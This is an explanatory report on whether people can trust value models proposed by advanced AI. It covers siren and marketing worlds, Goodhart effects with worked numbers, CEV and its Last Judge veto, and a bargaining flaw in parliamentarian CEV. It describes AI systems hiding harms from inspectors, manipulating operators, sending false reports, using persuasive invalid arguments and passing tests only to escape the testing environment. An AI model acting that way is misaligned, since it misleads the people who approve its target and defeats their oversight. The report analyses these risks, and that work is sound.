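# Persuasive but harmful value models: can people trust an account of their values proposed by an advanced AI?

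## What a value model is, and what it means for one to fail its audience

A value model is a description of what a person or group wants, precise enough for an AI to act on. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what people intend, have argued since the early 2000s about where such a description could come from. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) said that if human values have many parts, and a failure in just one, such as too little respect for freedom, could destroy nearly all the rest, then writing the description by hand is "difficult if not impossible". Researchers therefore keep returning to the idea of giving the job to the AI. A system much more capable than any human expert would study people, work out what they value, and ask them to approve the result.

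People might approve an AI's account of their values when they should have refused it, because an account can convince them and still be bad by their own standards. If a powerful AI then acts on that account, the damage could be very large.

Suppose a family hires an adviser to write a life plan that states what the family wants from the next thirty years and how much of one thing it would give up for another, such as income for time at home, or a bigger house for living near a grandmother. The plan has to be exact enough for a bank, an estate agent and a school to act on without asking the family for clarification. The adviser is paid only if the family signs the plan.

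The plan is a value model. The family is the audience, meaning the people who judge a proposed value model and decide whether to adopt it. Approval is the score the family gives the draft after whatever inspection it can manage. If the adviser writes forty drafts and brings the one the family is most likely to sign, the adviser is acting as an optimiser. In the AI case, an optimiser is a system that searches many options for the one that scores highest on some measure. The plan becomes the target once the bank and the others start carrying it out. For an AI, the target is the value model that the system actually pursues.

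A family can abandon its plan after a bad year, but people may not be able to abandon the target they give a sovereign AI. *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, by Chi and Thomas Cederborg, uses that term for a clever and powerful AI that acts on its target in the world without continuing human direction.

### Bad by which standards?

"Bad by the audience's own standards" can mean several things. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), written at the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, gives a small example in which all the meanings agree. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A plainly doesn't help him, and Yudkowsky offers different ways of saying why. Fred will be disappointed when he opens the box. He will look back and wish he had picked the other.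 He wanted the diamond all along, and would have picked box B had he known where it was. All of these complaints hold in Fred's case, but with a description of everything people want, some can hold when others don't.

On one reading, the standard is what the audience would judge today if it could see every consequence. The family would keep its current loyalties and prejudices, but it would also see the grandmother living alone in year twelve.

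On another reading, the test is what the audience would judge after years of learning, argument and reflection on themselves. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a darker version of his Fred example. Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real reason is that he hates Steve, though he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill. Showing Fred the consequences might not change his mind, since he wants Steve dead. But if his hatred faded, he would be horrified at his earlier self, and Yudkowsky thinks a helper should go by what the horrified Fred wants.

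We can also ask how people would find life under the target once they were living it, regardless of what they thought beforehand.

All of these standards need to be used with care. Life under the target is the weakest, because a target can change the people who live under it. Soares points out that an AI whose score depends on satisfying its operator's preferences may rate highly any action that manipulates the operator into wanting things that are easier to supply. A family that had slowly stopped missing the grandmother would report that the plan was going well. Reflection has problems too. Carlsmith had long leaned towards the view that an idealised version of a person settles what that person should value, but in *On the limits of idealized values* he worries that this standard is circular, may give no single answer, and makes people passive about choices they have to make for themselves.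 Present judgment is limited by the norms of its time. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000, and thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

From here on, "own standards" means what the audience would judge good if it saw the consequences fully and nobody had manipulated it. This is the present-judgment reading, which requires the least theory. Yudkowsky grades an extrapolated wish by its "distance" from the person. At short distance, the person would readily agree with the wish once somebody explained it. At medium distance, they would agree only after long education and argument, and at long distance, they can't make sense of the wish at all. This report's default is to stay at short distance. That means accepting the first Fred's judgment about Steve, which some writers consider too serious a drawback.

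### How a proposal becomes a target

The process runs in a loop, and information drops out at every step.

1. The AI searches. It starts from evidence about people, such as what they say, choose and complain about, and looks for a description that fits. Anything people never had occasion to say or do leaves no trace. Soares warns that training examples can cover every dimension their makers thought of and still miss one that matters.
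2. The AI presents a candidate. A value model for millions of people, together with its consequences over decades, is too big to show anyone, so the audience gets a summary, some worked cases and some arguments. The AI chooses which ones.
3. The audience inspects. It can follow up only a small share of the consequences, and for the rest it relies on reports, often from the same AI.
4. The audience answers, and on a yes the AI adopts the target. The answer may be a single word. Any unease that people couldn't put into words disappears here.

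Soares gives an example of how far a report can differ from the truth. An operator has a friend who must go into hiding. The AI can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, use the resources this saves to improve the operator's life, and report that the friend is safe. An operator who judges only by the reports, and trusts them, may well prefer the second option, though hardly anyone who knew where the friend was would prefer it.

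Inspection also affects the people doing it. A superintelligent search for persuasive arguments might find some that are invalid but extremely persuasive, even though, as Soares grants, arguments that persuade smart and sceptical people in ordinary life are often valid. Asking people to label such an argument "valid" or "invalid" doesn't help much, because they have to hear it first, and if it persuades them, they will label it valid anyway.

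When the audience refuses a proposal, the AI resumes its search knowing that this audience rejects proposals of that sort. That knowledge is useful for fixing the proposal, and just as useful for leaving the part they objected to out of the next summary.

### Where persuasive bad proposals come from

Deliberate deception is the easiest source of failure to picture. The adviser takes a secret commission from the estate agent and writes the plan around a house the family shouldn't buy. Similarly, an AI whose aims differ from the audience's could design a proposal to pass inspection while hiding something terrible. A future of that kind is called a siren world.

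Selecting for approval can favor persuasive but harmful value models even when no one is lying. A firm might have a hundred sincere advisers, keep the ones whose clients sign, and let the others go. After some years, its advisers would be good at getting signatures, whatever their plans are like to live under. Training an AI on approval, or letting it pick among thousands of drafts by expected approval, could similarly produce a marketing world that looks splendid, without any malice.

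The remaining case is honest error, which neither the AI nor the audience notices. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, with no intent to deceive, suggested training a system to recognise positive emotion in faces, voices and body language, and then building an AI to bring about as much of it as possible. Soares points out that the easiest way to get a high count under this kind-sounding goal is to make an enormous number of small animatronic dolls that set off the recogniser. The goal doesn't specify how big the smiling objects must be or whether they must be conscious, so an AI pursuing it would sacrifice both size and consciousness for a higher count. Hibbard acknowledged the error in 2012.

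The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A perfect lie detector would stop the adviser with the secret commission, but it would do little about the firm, whose advisers believe in their plans, and nothing about an honest error like Hibbard's. Outside critics with different blind spots have the best chance of catching honest errors, since nobody is working against them. The sources can also mix. If people approve of deceptive proposals more often than candid ones, selection for approval will favour deception, whether or not anybody intended it.

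### Why testing a value model is harder than testing a bridge

People rely on bridges and medicines they could not have designed, so it is fair to ask why a value model should be different. Engineers know what a bridge is for and roughly what loads it will carry. They can test it with weights before it opens and close it if a crack appears. Researchers running a drug trial choose the measure of success in advance and compare patients who take the drug with patients who don't. These checks miss some problems, and some drugs cause harm that appears only years later, but doctors can recognise that harm and a regulator can withdraw the drug.

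A value model for a sovereign AI affects a whole society for decades, and there is no second society for comparison. Withdrawing the model may also be impossible. Yudkowsky saw this problem and wanted the AI's target to include a way out: if people would object, on reflection, to what the AI was doing, it should rewrite its rules or shut down in an orderly way. But this works only if the AI predicts the objections correctly, and the audience has no independent way to check that.

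Audiences also have only partial knowledge to check a value model against. To mark one right or wrong, an examiner would already have to know what people value, and would then hardly need the AI. Some of what people value is known, though. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work, supposes that nearly all humans, however much they learned, would object to an AI turning them into paperclips, though they might never agree on the best pizza toppings. An audience that knows this much can reject the crudest failures, but it can't readily judge proposals that get all the obvious cases right.

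Soares adds two reasons why tests alone aren't enough. If the training examples leave out an important dimension of value, the tests probably do too. And an AI that can tell that it is being observed and that its operators dislike its aims may pass every test just because passing is the only way out of the testing environment.

### Coherent extrapolated volition and the last judge

The classic setting for this problem is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal for what a superintelligent AI should do. Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what they would want with better information and more thought. In Arbital's example, a friend asks for orange juice. The fridge has lemonade but no orange juice, so you bring lemonade, guessing that your friend would have asked for it if they had known. CEV would do this for everyone alive, and for much harder questions. Yudkowsky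 describes the result as what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The AI would act only where the extrapolated wishes agree.

CEV is a procedure for arriving at a value model, so an audience could approve the procedure before anyone knows the outcome, or examine the outcome before the AI acts on it. Arbital compares the first option to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron but can still agree to let experiment decide. However, a procedure can have faults that are hard to notice. Chi and Cederborg report that one prominent version of CEV, in which delegates negotiate in a parliament, had a dangerous flaw that nobody noticed for many years.

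Yudkowsky's way of checking the extrapolated outcome is the "Last Judge", a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness who would peek at the outcome and could only say whether to proceed or stop. He left open whether the finished theory would call for a judge, but he cited the judge as the protection when a critic pressed him on the awful things a majority might want.

The channel is deliberately narrow. In Arbital's example, the ancient Greeks build the machine. If they peek at the future it would produce, they see no glorious deaths in battle and feel tempted to correct it. If they refuse to peek on principle and the machine has a fault, their world may end up as paperclips. A yes-or-no answer would let them prevent this while giving them little room to meddle. As Yudkowsky puts it, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." He would allow the programmers perhaps three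 attempts at a design, which limits their influence over the future to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, the information needed to choose one of three options.

More attempts would also raise the chance that a flawed version passes the check. Arbital warns that if a project went through a dozen versions of CEV, the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. Suppose, for illustration, that every version is flawed and the judge has an independent one-in-ten chance of missing the flaw in each. The chance of stopping all twelve is 0.9¹², or about 28%, so a flawed version gets through about 72% of the time.

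A 0 from the judge is also hard to interpret. Yudkowsky considers it guaranteed that even a very good future would contain something that horrifies people today. The judge relies on present judgment, while CEV aims at judgment after reflection, so a sincere veto could stop either a catastrophe or moral progress comparable to the abolition of slavery. In one dilemma he gives the judge, infants are allowed to grow into something other than human, and their parents weep while others offer learned philosophical justifications. He doesn't expect that outcome, but admits that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would not get all ten right.

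One repair is to extrapolate the judge too, and give the veto to a wiser version of some real person. Cederborg, in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, doesn't oppose this, but he likens it to a seat belt, which becomes a danger to a driver who thinks it protects against everything. The veto might fail to trigger. A reckless team, certain of its target, might remove it. A careful team whose rival was about to launch something worse might disable the veto after it had stopped several launches, on the reasonable but wrong guess that it was faulty. Cederborg's longest argument is that even if the veto works as designed, the judge may approve the target it was meant to stop, because the extrapolated judge and the target can both rest on the same mistaken assumption.

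## The view that a hard search for approval finds targets that only look good

If an AI searches long enough for a target that a particular judge would like, that judge may approve a bad one, even without sharing any of its mistakes. Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, first makes this point with an evil AI, then argues that it doesn't depend on the AI being evil.

### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

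Armstrong imagines a superintelligent AI that is secretly evil. People ask it to design future worlds and to show them each design, with a plan for bringing that world about. If they approve, the plan goes ahead and the world turns out exactly as the design says. The AI does all of this honestly, and its makers have confined it so well that it controls only which futures people see.

People examining a possible future have what Armstrong calls inspection criteria, which include both their values and the way they examine it. The criteria therefore cover where they start, which hints they follow up, how they summarise what they have seen, and any tricks they know for finding out what is really going on. A future universe is far more complicated than any such set of criteria, so the AI can design a siren world, which satisfies all the criteria and contains as much misery as possible in everything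 they don't cover.

The way he describes someone falling for one is more unsettling than an ordinary con. The world looks odd or even wrong at first, but something about it makes the inspector look closer. As she digs, she finds patterns that confirm her ideas about a good life, including some she had never put into words. Every doubt leads her to more proof that the AI understands her. She comes away believing she has learned something about goodness, while the suffering is at a level of detail she will never reach.

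Armstrong then argues that the problem doesn't require an evil AI. If an evil AI could design such a world, that world is among the possible ones, and a search of all of them for the best score on the inspection criteria might find it. He accepts that siren worlds may be rare, since they need both the misery and the machinery to hide it. But he expects a full search to turn up marketing worlds instead, which score highest because everything in them serves to impress the inspector. Nobody has hidden anything in these worlds, but they may be terrible in every respect that the inspector doesn't score.

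On Armstrong's account, any check people add becomes part of the inspection criteria, because the criteria are defined as everything people use to decide. Suppose people rank the candidates by a summary, run an automated test on the leaders, and then have a person look over the winner. The search will then find a world that has a good summary, passes the test and looks good to the person.

Checks can still help, but how much they help depends on how hard the AI searches. Suppose one bad proposal in a thousand gets past each check, and the checks fail independently. Three checks then let through one bad proposal in a billion, which is enough protection for a team comparing a few hundred drafts. But an AI that searches through a trillion bad proposals will find about a thousand that pass all three.

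### From futures to value models

Armstrong writes about futures, which could hide something as bad as a torture chamber in a part that nobody inspects. A value model is a text, perhaps one short enough for people to read in full, leaving no part hidden.

But the audience cares about what happens when a powerful AI acts on the text, rather than the text itself, and that outcome is as large as any of Armstrong's worlds. His inspectors even have one advantage, because they can walk around in the future they are about to approve. Someone reading a value model sees a phrase like "respect each person's considered wishes" and has to guess what a superintelligent AI would do with the word "considered". Hibbard's goal takes only ten seconds to read, but it took more thought to see that it could lead to smiling dolls.

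Keeping the text short doesn't restrict the search much either. A text with just 100 places where the AI can choose between two wordings has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, versions.

A short text also leaves a great deal unsaid. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, model a designer who sends an AI a message of k bits about what the designer wants. The AI builds its objective from the message, so k must be at least the mutual information between the designer's real preferences and that objective, which is the number of bits one reveals about the other. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable AI that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes causes a catastrophe unless this mutual information is impractically large. A value model of a page or two therefore seems too short if, as they assume, everything the objective reflects about people's preferences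 has to come through the message. But a value model could include an instruction to study people and work out the rest.

Yudkowsky's *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example of how this could go wrong. Programmers define human values by reference to human brains. While the AI is young it knows little about brains, so it learns from what people say and do, including when they tell it that killing the housecat is bad. Later it scans a brain in full detail. The definition turns out to favor giving people heroin, because that is what brains want most under this definition. The AI now knows everything about brains that the definition depends on, so people shouting "stop!" no longer gives it any information. People who had approved the definition while the AI was still learning from what people said and did would have had good evidence that it worked.

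Armstrong's argument also applies to value models, except that the harm to look for is in the difference between a model's wording and what an AI would do with it. The audience mostly sees that difference through summaries and examples the AI has picked.

### Why the winner disappoints

Armstrong sees his problem as a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people try to maximise it. *Goodhart's Curse* gives the example of IBM, which once paid its programmers by the line of code. Paying this way makes the number of lines an even worse guide to productivity than before.

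A milder effect appears even when the measure has no bias and nobody reacts to it. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) consider someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but the highest is more likely than the others to have been raised by error, so on average the chosen option turns out worse than its estimate. With three equally good options and errors with a standard deviation of one unit, the average shortfall is 0.85 units. It drops to 0.54 when the true values lie one unit apart, and to 0.07 when they lie three units apart, because the option with the highest estimate is then usually the best one. These figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler published in 2007. The original paper gave 0.22 for the one-unit case because of a simulation error.

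Yudkowsky coined "Goodhart's Curse" for the combination of Goodhart's Law and the optimizer's curse. Suppose people have true values V and give a powerful AI a measure U that they hope will match V. An AI that searches for options with very high U will tend to find ones where U exceeds V. This can happen even if the AI isn't looking for errors in U and doesn't know there are any, because errors that overstate V raise U and are therefore common among the top-scoring options.

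The curse is worse where estimates are rougher. In one of his examples, five actions are worth $10 each, with estimates that are off by about $2, and another five lose $20 each, with estimates that are off by about $100. Someone who picks the action with the highest estimate will choose a losing one about nine times in ten. This matters for value models because people are probably worst at judging the strangest proposals.

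Smith and Winkler recommend treating high estimates with suspicion. Their method starts with a sensible guess about how good the options are likely to be and moves each estimate towards that guess, moving rough estimates further. This would rule out the five losing actions at once. But someone has to know how rough each estimate is, and Yudkowsky expects a wide enough search to find the options where that person is wrong.

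Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which optimising a measure can spoil it:

- Regressional: choosing a high score also means choosing a lucky error, as with the optimizer's curse.
- Extremal: the measure tracks the goal over the range people have seen, and stops doing so at extreme values. A wind gauge pushed past its design limit may read too low, so high readings no longer match the damage.
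- Causal: someone raises the measure in a way that does nothing for the goal, like a teacher who changes the grades.
- Adversarial: somebody else, with other aims, exploits the choice of measure. In a story from colonial India, which may not be true, the British paid for dead cobras and people began breeding them.

The evil AI's siren world is an adversarial case. A marketing world also involves luck, but its main problem is extremal, because no inspector learned to judge worlds from examples built to impress inspectors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the regressional effect the easiest to beat, using the kind of Bayesian correction that Smith and Winkler propose. It calls the extremal effect harder to anticipate because the change comes suddenly.

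### Three cases with numbers

Yudkowsky concedes that nobody had written out convincing conditions for his curse, and he mentions a simple case in which picking the top score works very well. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that how bad the top-scoring proposal is likely to be depends a lot on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly very large errors become less likely as their size increases. In the simple cases that follow, value means how good a proposal is by the audience's own standards.

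In a favorable case, approval is the sum of a proposal's value and an independent error, each following a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Approval then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the proposal with the highest approval out of 1,000 has an expected approval of about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. Value and error contribute equally to the spread, so on average half of that approval comes from value, or about 2.3.

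The audience gets half the value it expected, but 2.3 is still very good. The proposal with the highest true value among the 1,000 would average 3.24, so choosing by approval captures about 70% of what was available, and the chance of ending up with a below-average proposal is only about one in a thousand. Searching harder also helps, since a million proposals would raise the expected value to about 3.4. Among the very top scores, approval becomes a weaker guide to which proposal is better, but value keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this pattern benign in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*.

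Suppose instead that value is distributed as before but the error has a heavy tail. Every error is at least 1, and the chance that it exceeds x is 1/x², so one proposal in 100 has an error above 10 and one in 10,000 has an error above 100. Value almost never exceeds 4, so in a large search the proposal with the highest approval is usually one with a very large error. The most approved of ten proposals has an expected value of about 0.7. This falls to 0.08 for the most approved of 1,000 and 0.003 for the most approved of a million, even though the approval of the last averages more than 1,700. A small search therefore raises expected value, but a much larger one loses nearly all of that gain.

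Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if value and error are independent and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected value of the top-scoring proposals falls back to the average for all proposals. With light enough tails, the expected value rises without limit, provided that value has no upper bound.

"Catastrophic" here means no better than not having searched. How bad that is depends on what an average proposal is like. One reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the blog post from which the paper grew, objected that it isn't so terrible, since it leaves people where they started. An average proposal could be tolerable if the pool of value models contains drafts that sensible people might have written. But it would be a catastrophe if the pool contains mostly things like the random objective in an example from Marklund and colleagues.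 They compare a robot that acts at random, and so falls over and lies there, with a superintelligent robot that pursues a randomly chosen objective and rearranges the world into something we wouldn't recognise.

Light tails don't guarantee safety either, because they only help if the error is independent of value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which value again follows the standard bell curve. Proposals with a value between −1 and 1 get a bell-curve error with standard deviation 2, and all others get no error, so the audience judges the best proposals perfectly. Even so, nearly all the highest scores go to middling proposals with large positive errors, and the expected value of the winner goes to zero as the search grows. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors occur mostly in low-value proposals, and value falls to its minimum.

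Kwa and colleagues looked at the scores that two open reward models (models trained to predict human ratings) give to text, and found them consistent with light tails. But they think the errors probably aren't independent of quality. A comment on the blog post argues that a smart expert will form a decent opinion of an ordinary alignment proposal, but that if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation, there is no reason to expect the expert's error to behave like random noise.

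The last case involves no luck. An AI divides ten units of effort on a proposal between substance and appeal. Each unit spent on substance adds one point of value and one of approval, while each unit spent on appeal adds three points of approval and no value.

| Substance | Appeal | Approval | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 0 |

The proposal with the most approval has no substance. The more substance a proposal has, the less approval it gets, even though the audience gives credit for substance.

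Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a similar result for things that the measure omits entirely. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, increasing one always leaves less room for the others, and the AI's measure includes only some of them. If the optimization settles anywhere, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. In their example, the owner of a website that ranks posts cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and the well-being of the community, but measures only the first two. The total value to the owner rises for a while and then falls below where it started.

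The result with the ten units is fragile, however. If appeal earned 0.9 points per unit rather than three, the winning proposal would be all substance. A check that is hard to fake raises the points earned by substance relative to appeal, which can switch the winning proposal from all appeal to all substance. Diminishing returns also change the result. Suppose a units of appeal earn 3 × ln(1 + a) points, so that the first bit of appeal still earns three times as much as the same amount of substance, but later bits earn less. The best-scoring proposal then puts two units into appeal and eight into substance, which most people would be happy to accept.

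The fixed budget is also a strong assumption. A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* complained that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model rules out anything that improves two attributes at once, which is clearly unrealistic. For example, moving the family closer to the grandmother might make the adviser's plan more attractive and also improve the family's life.

### What a deceiver adds

In all three cases the AI selects proposals only for approval, regardless of their value. A deceiver instead looks for the lowest-value proposal that passes.

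In the friendly bell-curve case, whether a harder search helps depends on what the AI is aiming for. Suppose the audience accepts any proposal with an approval of at least 3. About 17 out of 1,000 proposals pass, and a deceiver aiming for low value would pick the worst of them, which has an expected value of about 0.4. That is slightly better than average but well below the 2.3 that an AI indifferent to value would find. With a million proposals, the indifferent AI's result rises to about 3.4, while the deceiver's falls to about −1.1.

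A real deceiver would also do more harm than these figures suggest, because it could write bad proposals deliberately and wouldn't have to wait for them to turn up by chance. We can learn little about this from evidence about indifferent AIs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an experimental study of what happens when models optimise an imperfect measure, warns that its models weren't powerful enough to manipulate the measure, and that its results may not hold for models that can. Even so, an indifferent AI can do serious harm. The outcomes that Marklund and colleagues call catastrophic don't require an agent that minimises the designer's true reward, though they say such an agent would typically do far worse.

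### What the conclusion depends on

To get from "the AI searched hard for approval" to "the target only looks good and adopting it would be a disaster", we need all of the following:

1. The audience's approval misses something that matters by its own standards.
2. The AI searches a very large space and presents the top scorer, or something close to it.
3. Among the top scorers, appeal is cheaper than substance, or errors are larger than the differences in value.
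4. The audience takes the scores more or less at face value, or can't correct them well enough.
5. What goes missing is important, and the audience can't change its mind later.

It is hard to dispute that approval is an imperfect measure of how good a target is. Whether an AI searches widely enough to find targets that only look good depends on how people build and use it, and experiments are needed to test whether training for approval makes a model search that hard. A cautious audience might discount approval scores fairly accurately in familiar cases but badly in unfamiliar ones.

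Most of the disagreement is about whether, among the value models that win the most approval, it is easier to make a model more appealing than to make it better. If it is, the argument is very strong. If it isn't, the friendly case applies, and people get less than they hoped for but still do well. Nobody has shown which of these holds for value models in general.

This view may also be very hard to prove. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, examine a more extreme hypothesis, that virtually any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it far enough. They take no position on whether it is true, but ask what a formal model would need to be informative about the argument. One of their conditions is that the things people care about can't be basic ingredients of the model. A model in which the agent has two buttons, "help" and "harm", is no use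 because it leaves out the hard part, which is how something like "harm" arises out of everything else. The three numerical cases fail by that standard, since each simply assumes a quantity called value. They can show what follows if appeal is easy to produce, but not whether it is.

### Is being good the easiest way to look good?

A bad world may be harder to make appealing than a good one. A world full of happy people passes a test for happy people without any further effort, while a world full of miserable people needs an elaborate system to make them look happy. Armstrong accepts that good worlds could outnumber siren worlds for this reason, and that someone choosing at random among the top scorers might then be more likely to pick a good one.

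He doesn't think it helps against marketing worlds, and he explains why with a contest between two superintelligences. One looks after a group of happy, independent people and doesn't force them to do anything. The other has human-looking puppets that will do or appear to feel whatever it likes. A human observer will rate both worlds on a scale that both superintelligences know. The contest suggests that the puppet world would score higher, because its superintelligence can make the puppets act out whatever the scale rewards.

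If puppets and happy people were scored on how happy they looked, the puppets should win. Their owner can make them do whatever happy people would do and then adjust anything that would raise the score, while happy people don't spend all day trying to look happy.

This is a good answer, but it relies on two features of the contest. First, the puppets are so well made that a human observer can't tell what they are. If she could look inside their heads, she would give them a happiness score of zero, so the answer works only where the observer can't inspect what matters. Second, the winner is whoever gets the highest possible score. *Goodhart's Curse* has an example that shows how this differs from merely scoring well. A world of truly happy people would contain more smiles than ours does, but perhaps only 10⁻³⁰ times as many as an AI could make by filling the world with molecular smiley faces.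 Goodness raises the score, so a good world may well come first among a modest number of candidates. It loses only when the search is thorough enough to find the smiley faces. Armstrong therefore advises searching less, or settling for a world that is merely acceptable.

The happy people's disadvantage takes a slightly different form for value models. A good value model will sometimes give answers its audience doesn't like, because it has to be right about consequences the audience hasn't thought through. An adviser who has worked out what the family really wants may have to tell them that the bigger house means the grandmother will live alone in year twelve, while an adviser who only wants the signature can leave that out. The honest adviser loses nothing by saying it if the family would have found out anyway, and may gain some trust. But when the family has no way of finding out, the honest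 plan is less attractive to them.

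## The view that even honest proposals can hide disasters, so people must analyse targets first

Armstrong's siren and marketing worlds get chosen because an AI searches hard for something people will approve. Thomas Cederborg thinks people could adopt a disastrous target without any such search. A few careful people could write it down in good faith, others could read it for years and find it reasonable, and an AI that carried it out exactly as intended could cause an outcome worse than human extinction.

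His remedy is alignment target analysis, which he and Chi set out in *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*. An analyst takes a proposed target, assumes a project succeeds in building an AI that pursues it, and asks what would happen next. The post builds largely on Cederborg's earlier writing. Chi says she hasn't thought deeply about many of its points and disagrees with some details, so the view rests mostly on Cederborg's work.

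Most work on AI safety tries to make an AI pursue the target its makers chose, but Cederborg worries about cases where this succeeds and the target itself is harmful. His simplest example is an AI that aims to reduce suffering. On any reasonable definition of suffering, killing everyone would end it, so making the AI better at pursuing this target makes the disaster more likely. He compares such a project to a revolution. The revolutionaries may lose a civil war, or they may overthrow the government and see a terrorist group seize power. A friend can warn them about the terrorists without working out how likely the revolution is to succeed.

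Hardly anyone needs an analyst to reject the suffering reducer. Cederborg's main case is a target whose flaw informed people did miss.

### A parliament for moral theories

The case starts with Bostrom (2009), who asked in *Moral uncertainty* how people should act if they don't know which moral theory is correct. His tentative answer, developed with the philosopher Toby Ord, was an imaginary parliament. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does whatever the parliament decides.

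Under ordinary majority voting, delegates for a theory with 51% of the seats would win every vote and never need to bargain. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that the vote is a lottery, in which an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning. The option with the most votes actually always wins, but the delegates don't know this, so they bargain as if the lottery were real.

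Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, illustrate the idea with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Her parliament has 40 delegates who count only human welfare, 30 who also count animals like pigs, 10 who count all animals, including clams, and 20 who forbid pork. The 40 favour the pie, which Kira would enjoy most, but the other 60 strongly oppose it, and 10 of them also strongly oppose the linguine. Delegates have a reason to bargain until the options they strongly oppose have no votes. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the curry, which is few delegates' favourite but none strongly opposes.

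They think the lottery protects minorities and gives even a large majority a reason to make concessions until the draw contains "no ballots they would strongly want to avoid being drawn". They also think the parliament resists fanaticism, by which they mean letting an improbable theory control a decision because the stakes would be enormous if it were true.

### The same parliament for people

CEV needs some way to combine the wishes of people who disagree. In 2016 the Arbital entry on CEV proposed using Bostrom's parliament, which in effect gives every person a delegate. Cederborg calls the result parliamentarian CEV, or PCEV. The aim was to let a small group that strongly opposes cruelty to animals outweigh a majority that gains little from it, so that animal-rights activists wouldn't have to seize control of the AI to protect animals.

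The same rule also helps a small group that strongly wants cruelty. Cederborg and Chi note that this hardly matters among moral theories, since few people believe in a theory that demands the punishment of other theories. But among billions of people, some will want to hurt others. Cederborg gives the example of a belief that has been common in many times and places, that heretics deserve eternal torture in hell.

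Suppose 1% of people want hell for everyone else, and the other 99% want heaven for everyone. To an ordinary person, heaven is worth 1, no future at all is worth 0, and hell is worth −100. If the bargaining fails, the delegates expect a draw in which one randomly chosen person decides everyone's future. An ordinary person's expected value is then

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01.

This is slightly worse than nothing, so an ordinary person's delegate would accept a future worth nothing to that person if the fanatics gave up hell in return.

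Yudkowsky conceded the point in a note he added to Arbital in 2023. He credits Cederborg, says that the 1% could "steal the entire future", and agrees that this is more than enough reason not to start the bargaining from a random dictator. He adds that anyone who can't reliably see the problem, "potentially including Eliezer", isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

The flaw is especially odd because the 1% could never win the real vote. The 99% would give up their future for protection against a draw that would never take place.

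The calculation relies on several assumptions:

- The delegates represent people perfectly, believe in the lottery, and vote once on everything. Cederborg grants the perfect representation on purpose, to show that the flaw survives it.
- The 99% agree about heaven. If they didn't, they would expect less from the draw and might concede even more.
- The fanatics really want hell and aren't bluffing to get a better deal.
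- Hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good.

The last assumption is easier to judge as a gamble. It means someone offered a chance of heaven would turn it down if the risk of hell were greater than 1 in 101. Many people would probably refuse at much smaller risks, at least if hell lasted forever.

Changing the share of fanatics and the badness of hell changes what an ordinary person expects from the draw:

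| Share who want hell for others | Hell as bad as heaven is good | Hell 100 times as bad | Hell 10,000 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | −0.01 | −99.01 |
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.90 | −9.00 |
| One in a million | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Cederborg expects something at least as bad as the right-hand column, because hell here means whatever a superintelligent AI could devise if asked to hurt people as much as possible. In his version of the story, the fanatics settle for a "lesser" punishment. For each heretic, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds that the heretic will care about deeply, and torments them for 10¹⁵ years. The heretics' delegates agree because they believe refusing would leave a small chance of something far worse.

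### What the fanatics would get

The figure of −0.01 is the least ordinary people would accept, and they might get more. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, model moral theories as bargainers and use a standard rule called the Nash bargaining solution. The rule measures each party's gain over its disagreement point, which is what it would have if the talks failed. It then picks the option with the largest product of these gains, giving more weight to parties that have more support.

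We can apply the same rule to people. Suppose the fanatics also care about resources, and would value a guaranteed 2% of the world's resources as much as their chances in the draw. With the parties weighted 99 to 1, the Nash solution gives the fanatics about 3% of the resources. That is extortion, but far less than stealing the entire future. Yudkowsky's note describes the most that fanatics of this kind could demand.

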